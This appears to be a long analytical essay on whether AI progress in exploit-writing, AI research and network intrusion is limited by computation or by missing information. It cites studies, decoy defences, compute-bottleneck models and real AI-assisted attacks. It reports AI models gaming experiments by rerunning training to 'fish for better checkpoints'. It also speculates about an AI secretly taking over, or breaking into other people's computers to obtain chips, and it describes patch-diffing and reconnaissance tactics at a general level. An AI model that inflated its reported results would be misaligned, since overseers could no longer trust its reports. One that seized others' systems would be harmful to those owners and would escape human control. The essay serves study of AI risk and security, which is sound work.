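Anthropic made a cleaner comparison by giving two of its models the same task: turning software flaws into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, but it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with a stronger model, Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times and got part of the way 29 more times.

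The Firefox result is good evidence that writing exploits is limited by computation. Both models worked on the same flaws in the same code, and nobody had to discover new facts about Firefox in between, so only the quality of the reasoning changed. The kernel runs support the same conclusion. Kernel flaws often go unnoticed for years, so many of the 948 were probably already in the public code in July, when the weaker model missed them.

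OpenAI examined a sample of 166 exploits by GPT-6 Cyber and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. It has not published the details.

All 948 flaws require the attacker to already have an account or a running program on the machine, and OpenAI tested the exploits only on particular configurations, so the run doesn't show that AI can break into every Linux server. The scouts chose the 7% of the code that looked most rewarding, so multiplying 948 by 14 wouldn't give a sound estimate of the number of flaws in the whole kernel.

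### More flaws in all kinds of software

Discoveries are also rising outside one company's experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's main maintainers, has charted the number of security flaws that each new version fixes. The average was about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19, according to TechSpot (2026), but AI discoveries are now pushing the number towards 2,000. The kernel team gives an official flaw number to almost any bug that might affect security, so most of these flaws are much less serious than the 948.

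Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) looks at software in general and concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find flaws and what kinds they find. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google*, 2026).

The types of flaw AI finds are also worrying. Half of them allow remote code execution, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). An attacker can use such a flaw to run programs of their choice on somebody else's machine from a distance, without the account that the kernel exploits require. These flaws are more common among AI's discoveries than among other vulnerabilities, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026).

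But AI may not be especially good at finding that kind of flaw. People choose which programs it searches, and have good reason to start with those that accept data from the internet, because mistakes there are more likely to allow remote attacks. They may also report the serious flaws first. A fair test would give AI and human researchers the same programs to search.

Attackers are also exploiting more flaws. Google counted 141 flaws that attackers used in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. However, the 141 are well under 1% of the flaws disclosed in those months.

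Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous known flaws, not to a flood of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the software's maker knows about them. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program than to have it look for unknown flaws. The comparison shows which lines the maker changed, and those lines usually contain the mistake. A patch therefore narrows the search from millions of lines to a few dozen, and users need to install it before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw.

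### Is checking really cheap?

To check a suspected flaw, the agents first had to write an exploit, which can take much longer than suspecting the flaw. Running the exploit in a virtual machine can then show within minutes whether it gains root access.

In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what they call the hypothesis–verification asymmetry, the difference between the time it takes to suspect a flaw and the time it takes to verify that suspicion. They recorded 300 runs in which Qwen3.8-Flash, a Chinese AI model, searched open-source programs for flaws. Another AI then sorted the recorded time into forming suspicions and verifying them. Verifying one suspicion took 11.1 times as long as forming it, and verification took up 73.8% of the total time.

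The agents could not check every flaw they suspected. In an average run, the agent listed 32 suspected flaws, started to verify 24 of them, and gave up on 63% of those attempts, so it finished checking only about nine. The number of real flaws it found depended heavily on which suspected flaws it chose to pursue.

OpenAI's timings for the kernel are similar. Its agents took 12 hours to find the suspected flaws and 30 hours to reproduce three-quarters of them, so reproduction took 71% of the total. Both projects spent most of their time on checking, but the closeness of 71% to 73.8% is probably a coincidence, since OpenAI used a different model and many agents working at once, and its 42 hours don't include writing exploits.

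Zhang and colleagues count several of an agent's activities as verification: tracing how data moves through the program, working out whether an outsider's input can reach the suspicious line, running the program, and constructing an input that triggers the flaw. Once the agent has such an input, confirming the result takes little work. In their later experiments, a server fed the input to the program again and checked for the crash.

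Finding a flaw in the kernel is like factoring a large number. A computer can quickly tell that a number like RSA-896 is not prime, which corresponds to suspecting a flaw, but finding its prime factors is slow. In both cases, checking a proposed answer is much faster than finding one.

Ruling out a suspected flaw can be even harder. One input that crashes the program proves that the flaw exists, but to be certain that it doesn't, the agent would have to show that no input can ever trigger it. Testing a thousand inputs without a crash proves very little, because the next one might crash the program. By Rice's theorem, no single method can rule out such flaws in every program that lacks them, and agents with limited time usually stop without knowing the answer.

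All of this work is still computational. The agent has the complete source code and can run it as often as it likes. Whether a given input causes a crash follows from the code, the input and the rules of the processor. Running the program in a virtual machine calculates the answer from these, which is easier than working it out in one's head. By contrast, a biologist who adds a drug to a dish of cells learns something that wasn't in any file beforehand.

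(A few flaws are exceptions. They depend on the exact timing of a real chip or on behaviour that its maker never documented, so somebody has to test them on the physical device.)

A better or faster AI model speeds up much of the verification as well as the rest of the search, because tracing data and designing inputs are mostly thinking. If verification were only waiting for programs to run, instant thinking would save just the 26.2% of the time spent on other work and make the search about 1.36 times faster. Zhang and colleagues don't report how verification time divides between thinking and waiting. However it divides, more processors would shorten much of the waiting, which isn't true of waiting for cells to grow.

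### Decoys in public code

If agents have time to check only some of their suspicions, a defender who doesn't know where a program's real flaws are can still protect it by giving the agents more things to suspect. Zhang and colleagues built RedHerring, a system that does this by adding decoys to a program's code. Keith Adams's essay on hardness proposed decoys based on hard number problems, and RedHerring in effect tests that idea.

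Each decoy contains code that resembles a real flaw from the past, in which outside data appears to reach a dangerous operation. To get there, the data must meet a condition that no data can meet. This makes the decoy safe, but an attacker can't easily tell that from reading the code.

Suppose, for example, that the program reaches the dangerous operation only if someone enters a whole number whose square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. An attacker could try 1, 2, 3 and so on, getting remainders of 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 3 and 16, without ever seeing a 2. The defender knows that 2 will never appear, because 33 is 3 × 11. Any number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33 also leaves 2 when divided by 3, but a square divided by 3 leaves only 0 or 1.

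With a number as small as 33, the attacker can quickly try every possibility or spot the factors, so RedHerring uses the product of two very large primes. Having chosen the primes, the defender can prove in a fraction of a second that the condition is impossible. The attacker sees only the product and the remainder in the code. Telling whether the condition can be met from these two numbers alone is a problem closely related to factoring, and nobody has published a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer.

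The defender also has to choose the remainder carefully, because a quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol can sometimes show, from the public numbers alone, that no square leaves that remainder. The calculation gives 1 for the remainders of squares (apart from those that share a factor with the product), so any other result would expose the decoy. But it also gives 1 when the remainder is impossible for both primes separately, because it multiplies together a −1 for each prime. The remainder 2 in the example has this property, since no square leaves 2 when divided by 11 either. RedHerring always picks remainders like this, so the calculation can't distinguish its decoys from conditions that somebody could meet.

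Zhang and colleagues call the two primes a private certificate. The primes are hidden information in the everyday sense, because they would make the answer obvious and only the defender knows them. But the public product determines both primes, just as an RSA public key determines the private key. In Traub's terms, the radius of information is zero, because the code fits only one answer. An attacker with unlimited computing power could identify every decoy without any more information.

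An agent with three hours can't take advantage of that, so the primes might as well be missing. But if someone found a fast way to factor, every decoy of this type would become easy to recognise, including those in programs that people had already downloaded. The paper also gives versions based on other problems, such as one about error-correcting codes, and these would probably remain hard to recognise.

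To measure the effect, the researchers prepared 70 test cases from 33 open-source projects. They ran five AI models on each case with and without five decoys, allowing up to three hours and 300 rounds of work per run. The decoys reduced the number of real flaws the models found by 38.7% to 60.4%. The models used 30.6% to 51.5% of their output on the decoys, and those that devoted more output to them had a larger drop in real flaws found.

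Models could pursue a red herring even when they suspected it was one. In one run on libxml2, a widely used program for reading structured text, Qwen3.8-Flash said it suspected a red herring but couldn't rule out a real flaw. It went on to submit five inputs that failed to cause a crash.

Warning Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys only reduced the loss from 60.4% to 37.2%. The warning also made the model find fewer flaws in programs without decoys, presumably because it dismissed some real flaws as fakes. A defender might therefore gain something just by announcing decoys that don't exist.

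Further tests on the same model showed that the decoys worked best when they put suspicious code behind a condition that depended on a hard number problem. They were less effective when the condition was simple and obviously never true, or when there was nothing suspicious behind the hard condition. Harmless code behind a simple condition was the least effective, even though the model wrote more about it than about either of those weakened decoys. The model did not identify a possible flaw in this code, so it had nothing to verify.

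The results support both sides of the earlier dispute about hardness. Adams was right that programmers can use hard problems to slow down an AI. But the agents still found about 40% to 61% as many flaws as before, which fits Gwern's point that an agent can often get what it wants without solving the hard problem. Here, an agent could ignore the decoy and look for flaws elsewhere.

An attacker could also spend more to make up for the discoveries lost to decoys. If discoveries rose in proportion to the budget, this would take between 1.6 and 2.5 times as much money. The real figure is probably higher, because flaws usually get harder to find as a search goes on. But OpenAI's cost per kernel exploit fell by a factor of 2.4 between July and October, about the same size as the decoys' effect. Defenders could respond with more decoys, and the benefit was still growing when the researchers went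 from three decoys to five.

Adding the decoys takes fairly little time. Preparing the material for all 70 cases took 30 hours, and inserting five decoys into one of them took another 69 minutes on average. With the decoys in place, the programs ran less than 1% slower and passed all their existing tests, though their source code grew by 13.8%.

Decoys would be much harder to use in Linux. Developers discuss kernel changes on public mailing lists, and the code's full history is open to everyone, so an attacker could look up when a suspicious piece of code was added or search a version from before the decoys. Somebody would also have to keep the primes secret from most of the thousands of people who work on the kernel, who would then waste time on the decoys too. Companies that develop their code in private and publish only finished versions could hide decoys more easily.

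## AI research: digital experiments that need a great deal of computing

The agents that searched the Linux kernel could try an attack in a virtual machine and see the result within minutes. People who develop AI systems also work almost entirely on computers, but some of their tests use thousands of chips for days or weeks.

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, engineers give it text, measure how badly it predicts the next word, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this a huge number of times. The company training the model can read every weight at any point, along with all the code and text.

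Even so, nobody can reliably tell from all this whether a change to the training method will produce a better model. Researchers usually find out by training one model with the change and one without it, then comparing their scores.

Strictly speaking, not knowing a model's score before training is a problem of computational hardness, because the code, the text and the starting weights determine the score, apart from small rounding differences between chips. But there is usually no way to get the exact score without doing the training, so the researcher has to wait for it much as a biologist waits for cells to grow. Traub described information as "priced", meaning that obtaining it uses resources, and here the resource is computing.

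OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, gives examples of how much computing these experiments need. One task involves pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, and a single run takes 18,432 hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. That is about two years on one chip or 18 hours on a thousand. The largest model in the task has about 2.5 billion weights, which is small by the standards of the leading companies. Another task uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for successes, and takes 20,864 hours per run.

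### Nine hundred times the labour

In March 2024 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, providing 900 times as much labour in total. The copies would run on additional chips, and the computing available for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate.

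The five researchers guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, according to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Most thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so having many more ideas wouldn't help enormously.

The researchers agreed that L, the wait for each test in the earlier model, would stay long, but they disagreed about r, the factor by which better thinking reduces the number of tests. One thought that many people already choose experiments well, and that random noise in the results limits how much better anyone could choose. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so a better-informed researcher could pick more of them. The copies could also read the entire research literature, stop hopeless runs early, and avoid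 experiments that answer the wrong question.

The researchers expected small experiments to benefit more than large ones. A small experiment mostly requires somebody's time to write the code, and the copies would cut that time dramatically. Large runs waste less time on coding mistakes, because engineers usually find those at a smaller scale first.

The sample was very small, only five people, and Forethought found them through its professional contacts. It considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. However, the scenario gave the company only more and faster researchers, not more intelligent ones, so it may understate what a superintelligence could do.

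### Can labour replace computing?

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems write better algorithms, which make better AI systems, at an increasing pace and without any more chips. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher who takes the possibility seriously, thinks the best objection is that the loop would run short of computing power. His paper *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) sets out two forms of this objection.

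Intuitively, researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and experiments need chips. Better planning would get more out of the same chips, but only until the experiments are as efficient as they can be. Meanwhile, the easy discoveries run out and each new one takes more experiments, so progress slows.

The second form borrows a formula that economists use for factories:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

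Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour (not the waiting time from the earlier model) and K is computing. All three start at 1. ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. A negative ρ means that a shortage of one input limits what more of the other can add. In a bakery with one oven, for example, a second baker may help a little, but a hundredth won't produce any more bread. If ρ is negative and computing stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ).

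The table shows what the formula predicts for Forethought's 900-fold increase and for unlimited labour.

| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | no limit |

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used the −0.4 in the second row to argue that a software-only explosion might soon end. The figure comes from a study of American manufacturing. If it applied to AI research, even an unlimited number of perfect researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. Davidson puts economists' estimates in general between −1.2 and −0.15. The guesses of Forethought's five researchers correspond to values from −1 to about −0.07, so asking AI experts hardly narrows the range.

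Davidson gives several reasons to think that computing limits AI research less than machinery limits a factory. The factory data usually come from places where the ratio of labour to machines varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. The data also show what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become much more intelligent or think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everybody at a company were as good at research as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

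Another reason is that research can reduce the computing each experiment needs. If a better algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model to a given standard, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that standard. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson replies that the world has had enough chips for fewer and fewer of those over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This reply is good but not decisive, because the number of AI researchers also grew a lot in those years and may have made up for the lost experiments.

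Davidson also finds the ceilings in the table implausibly low, given how much an unlimited supply of researchers could do with today's chips. But the sceptic disputes how much they could do, so this argument will mostly persuade people who already agree.

In principle, thinking could replace computing completely, because enough AIs could do a neural network's arithmetic by reasoning through it. Davidson admits that this isn't feasible. The AIs would run on chips and use far more computing than they saved.

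In a comment on Davidson's post, a reader imagined today's AI companies with the same staff but only one person with an abacus to do their calculations. With ρ near −0.4, the formula would predict that modern chips, about ten million billion times faster, could make AI research only a few times faster. This is absurd, so either the formula is wrong over such large ranges or its results depend heavily on whether labour and computing start in balance. Davidson and Epoch AI both assumed that they do.

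Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that a shortage of computing hardly slows the early stages of a software intelligence explosion but could well stop the later ones. With ten times the labour, the formula has research going 2.8 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast if it is 0, which is a small difference. With 900 times the labour, the two paces differ threefold. Davidson puts the chance of such an explosion at 10–40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year and without new hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

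### Improvements that appear only at scale

Epoch AI has also pointed out that some improvements help only at large scale. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. Researchers who tested it only on small models could have abandoned one of the field's most useful methods.

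A careful researcher can sometimes avoid this mistake. Suppose method A's error halves with every 100-fold increase in computing, while method B's halves with every tenfold increase, but B's error starts out eight times as large. With a thousand times as much computing, B's error is still nearly three times as large as A's, and the two become equal only at a million times. Yet testing both methods at one, ten and a hundred times the starting amount shows B's error falling from 8 to 4 to 2, while A's falls from 1 to 0.7 to 0.5. Extending these trends predicts that B will eventually have the smaller error, and the three small tests use about a ten-thousandth as much computing as a single test at the point where the errors become equal.

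Extrapolating from small experiments only works if the trend is visible at small scale and continues at larger scale. If a method has no effect until a model reaches a certain size, tests on smaller models won't reveal the effect. More intelligent researchers might still predict it from theory, but if they can't, they have to do the large run.

### Can AI do the research yet?

In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tests whether AI systems can invent training methods on their own. The researchers picked a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours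 for experiments and no internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method slowed training. With similar training times, it achieved only 15%, apparently by reusing older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Scores vary by chance from run to run. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if nothing has improved. A score is therefore a less reliable test of success than checking whether a kernel exploit gains root access. To tell a small improvement from luck, researchers have to repeat the experiment, which uses even more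 computing.

The computing budget was small, about a sixth of what one run of OpenRSI's pre-training task needs. But a shortage of computing can't fully explain the poor results. Epoch AI also tried newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and they still couldn't quite match it. They knew the idea but lacked the skill to carry it out well enough, a problem a more capable model might not have. The test also covered only one invention, so it is weak evidence of how well AI would find others.

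An earlier study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), had a similar result. It gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the study concluded that they couldn't yet do open-ended research of this kind.

AI systems are improving much faster at work that a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this progress with the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined as how long skilled people need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) traces the horizon from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. The horizon had been doubling about every four months, according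 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks to METR's tests and found that progress was still rapid.

The trend is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Horizons based on tests are also much longer than those in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from general test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had collected on their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate,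 the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Models are also weaker at judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. This matters for the dispute about r because better programming makes small experiments cheaper, but deciding which expensive experiments are worth running takes judgment, where models have improved less.

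### Are the companies speeding up?

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured, in a small experiment, how much a better model helps a human researcher. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, each with one of two Anthropic models that METR assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times faster. But a shorter running time is easy to measure, and this task didn't require anyone to choose a research question.

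METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing its data and interviewing about 15 employees. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

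If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labour by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that a growing supply of training chips also contributes to progress. If that growth hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. With ρ at zero and fixed computing for experiments, the pace in the formula equals the square root of labour, so labour must have increased four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelvefold.

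If ρ were −1, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of algorithmic progress, so a speed-up of two to three times would be at or beyond the limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the most pessimistic views about computing bottlenecks are wrong, but that a shortage of computing could still slow progress later on. Progress might also slow if many of the best algorithms work only at ever larger scales.

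However, Anthropic's computing for experiments wasn't fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy its researchers more chips when they become more productive. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling the pace therefore takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing also doubles. Allowing for such purchases, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If that is right, the doubling of Anthropic's pace is weaker evidence that thinking can replace experiments, because the company was also running more experiments.

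METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the assessment that matters most here. METR could settle some of the uncertainty about bottlenecks if it were free to publish what it saw.

By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), its safety report on the model of that name. Some parts of the research were becoming automated, though people remained involved. AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

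On 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to an interview covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two statements don't necessarily conflict. AI could contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up, if discoveries are getting harder. The laboratory may also have changed between October and late November, when it was releasing several models in quick succession. But the report deserves more weight, because it is a detailed 217-page assessment, while Kavukcuoglu's reported remarks include no figure for the speed-up.

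### Between software and the laboratory

AI researchers can observe their systems as well as Linux kernel developers can, because they can record everything that happens during training. They can also save a copy of a half-trained model and return to it if a change goes wrong. Small tests need little computing and give usable scores, although researchers who don't repeat them can be misled by chance results.

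Large tests are expensive and slow, and a failed one wastes computing time that could have been used to train something else. Failure rarely does any other harm, unless the AI research is a step in a secret takeover, in which case a large unexplained training run might alert somebody.

Extra chips can shorten the wait for results, because engineers can spread one training run over more processors, up to a point, or run many small experiments at once. But more intelligence can't supply those chips directly. Somebody has to buy them, build them or take over computers that already have them.

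## Breaking into live computer networks

An AI system that needed more chips, and could neither buy nor build them, would have to break into other people's computers. That is a different problem from finding flaws in the Linux kernel, where the agents could read all the code and attack private copies of it. An outsider can't see how a company's computers connect to one another, which passwords its staff use, what software its programmers have written or which alarms it has set. Many of these facts change from week to week. The outsider also has no copy of the network to practise on, and a failed attempt may alert its defenders.

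Attackers can't deduce a randomly chosen password, however intelligent they are. Much of the difficulty of breaking into a network therefore comes from missing information, as in the finger game in the first section, even though the target is digital.

### Reconnaissance as a kind of experiment

Security specialists call gathering these facts reconnaissance. An attacker might send a request to a company's server to find out what kind of software it runs, read job adverts to learn which products the company uses, or start a conversation with an employee. Each works like an experiment, because the attacker learns something that wasn't in any file they already had.

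Most of these experiments are much quicker than growing cells. A server responds in a fraction of a second, and an attacker can probe thousands of servers at once. But an employee may take days to reply to a message, and the attacker can't shorten that wait by thinking faster. Within a single attack, the wait for each test (L in the earlier model) can therefore range from milliseconds to weeks.

The model assumed that a failed test only wastes time, which isn't true here. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attack needs 500 probes of a network and the defenders have a 1% chance of noticing each one. The chance that all 500 go unnoticed is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If better thinking cuts the number of probes to 125, the chance rises to 28%. Needing a quarter of the tests could at best make a laboratory project four times faster, but here it makes success about 43 times more likely. (Real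 probes aren't independent, since a security team that has dismissed one odd event may dismiss the next hundred like it.)

Speed also helps the attacker. An alarm stops an attack only if someone responds before the attack is over, and an AI that does in minutes what used to take days gives defenders less time to respond.

Defenders can make some of the missing information impossible to work out. If a guard can watch only one of two doors each night and tosses a coin to choose, any burglar, however clever, will meet the guard half the time. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to computer networks. In one of its examples, the attacker has two good routes to the target. The defender's best strategy is to put 67.4% of the monitoring on a point along one route and 32.6% on a point along the other, and the best possible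 attacker then succeeds only about 3.5% of the time.

Like the one-time pad, this defence relies on a random choice rather than a hard calculation, so more intelligence doesn't defeat it. But the 3.5% figure depends on the defender having an accurate map of every route, which most companies probably don't have. The same kind of analysis also helps attackers. In 44 trials on simulated networks, it raised the success rate of the paper's AI agents from 20.0% to 42.9%. Many of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops AI security tools, so they have some interest in the result.

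### Tests on simulated companies

A cyber range is a group of computers, usually virtual machines, that imitates an organisation's network. The agent starts out knowing little or nothing about the layout and has to explore it, so a range tests reconnaissance as well as exploit writing.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security.

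Zero Energy, the hardest test so far, has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a way in, so the agents had to find unintended weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI used for its first search of the Linux kernel in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the speed of progress surprised the institute.

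All three models faced the same range with the same facts hidden. The newer ones did better because they reasoned better, including about what to look at. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that the institute saw the Astra models carry out "original and experimental security research" for the first time. This is good evidence that r, the factor in the earlier model by which better thinking reduces the number of tests, can be large in digital work even when the solver starts with little information.

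The result is weaker evidence about real companies because a range is a replica. The institute can restart the range after a failed run, while an attacker who sets off an alarm at a real company may lose access for good. Designers also can't easily reproduce the habits of thousands of employees, or a network that changes during an attack.

Some of these differences favour the attacker, since a real company has people to trick and often has forgotten old machines. The range results could therefore overstate or understate what the models would achieve, and only attacks on live networks can show which.

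The institute also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the results measure the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could persuade them to do.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up a group of AI agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in under six hours, fixing their own technical problems along the way. Their traffic came from the victim's own internet addresses, so it looked legitimate. But the attacker had broken in before the agents started work, so the case provides little evidence about whether AI can break into a network.

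### A patch as a source of information

On 16 November 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported finding attackers using AI with no human operator to turn security patches into attacks. Two months earlier, it had said it knew of no fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes exploit_agent, a system Google found on a server that its owner had left exposed. The system used several language models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When the comparison pointed to a likely flaw, the system wrote an exploit and ran it automatically.

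Faisal (2026) notes in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that a patch often comes with release notes and published research as well as the changed code. Once an attacker has all of these, the remaining problem is mostly computation.

The patch doesn't reveal which organisations use the program and haven't yet installed the fix. For a web application, the attacker can often find out by sending a request to each site and reading the reply. This wouldn't work from outside for a program that runs only inside a company's own network, which may be why exploit_agent concentrated on web applications.

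The operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google also found stolen data on the server, so some of the attacks had evidently worked. However, the server also held ordinary hacking scripts, including one for removing rival attackers' tools, so some of the data may not have come from the AI system.

Google observed that AI agents acting without restrictions leave a conspicuous trail, which for now makes them easier to detect. Detection matters less to someone attacking thousands of small websites than to someone who needs to spend weeks inside one well-guarded company's network.

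### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it. The attackers probably couldn't have relied on a published patch, because they needed to know which engineers could move the exchange's money and how to gain access to those engineers' computers.

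*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarise Binance's own account. A wallet here is a store of cryptocurrency.

| Date | What happened | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with | The engineer's duties and the names of colleagues |
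| September | A second engineer, who was looking for a new job, ran a "coding test" from a company that didn't exist | A foothold on that engineer's computer |
| 20 October | The attackers used that computer together with one of Binance's internal AI tools | Control of two wallet developers' computers |
| 29 October | They ran a script against the service that approves transfers | About $6.3 billion |

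Binance noticed the June infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords. This ended the attackers' access, but they kept what they had learned about who did which job, which a company can't change as easily as a password.

In the final stage, the attackers took 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. Sabin (2026), in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*, reports an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that they moved billions of dollars in as little as 20 minutes. Binance's staff responded more slowly. Suspending withdrawals wasn't enough because the attackers had changed the permissions on the wallets, so Binance had to invent procedures to take the permissions back. The last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first. By then or soon afterwards, Binance and others had frozen about $2.85 billion, or 45%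 of the total.

Making the last 20 minutes instant would have saved the attackers almost no time, because the attack had already taken five months. Those months included waiting for the engineer to answer a message and complete several rounds of interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive. Five months is an upper limit on the time such an attack needs, because the attackers may have been busy elsewhere or waiting for a good moment.

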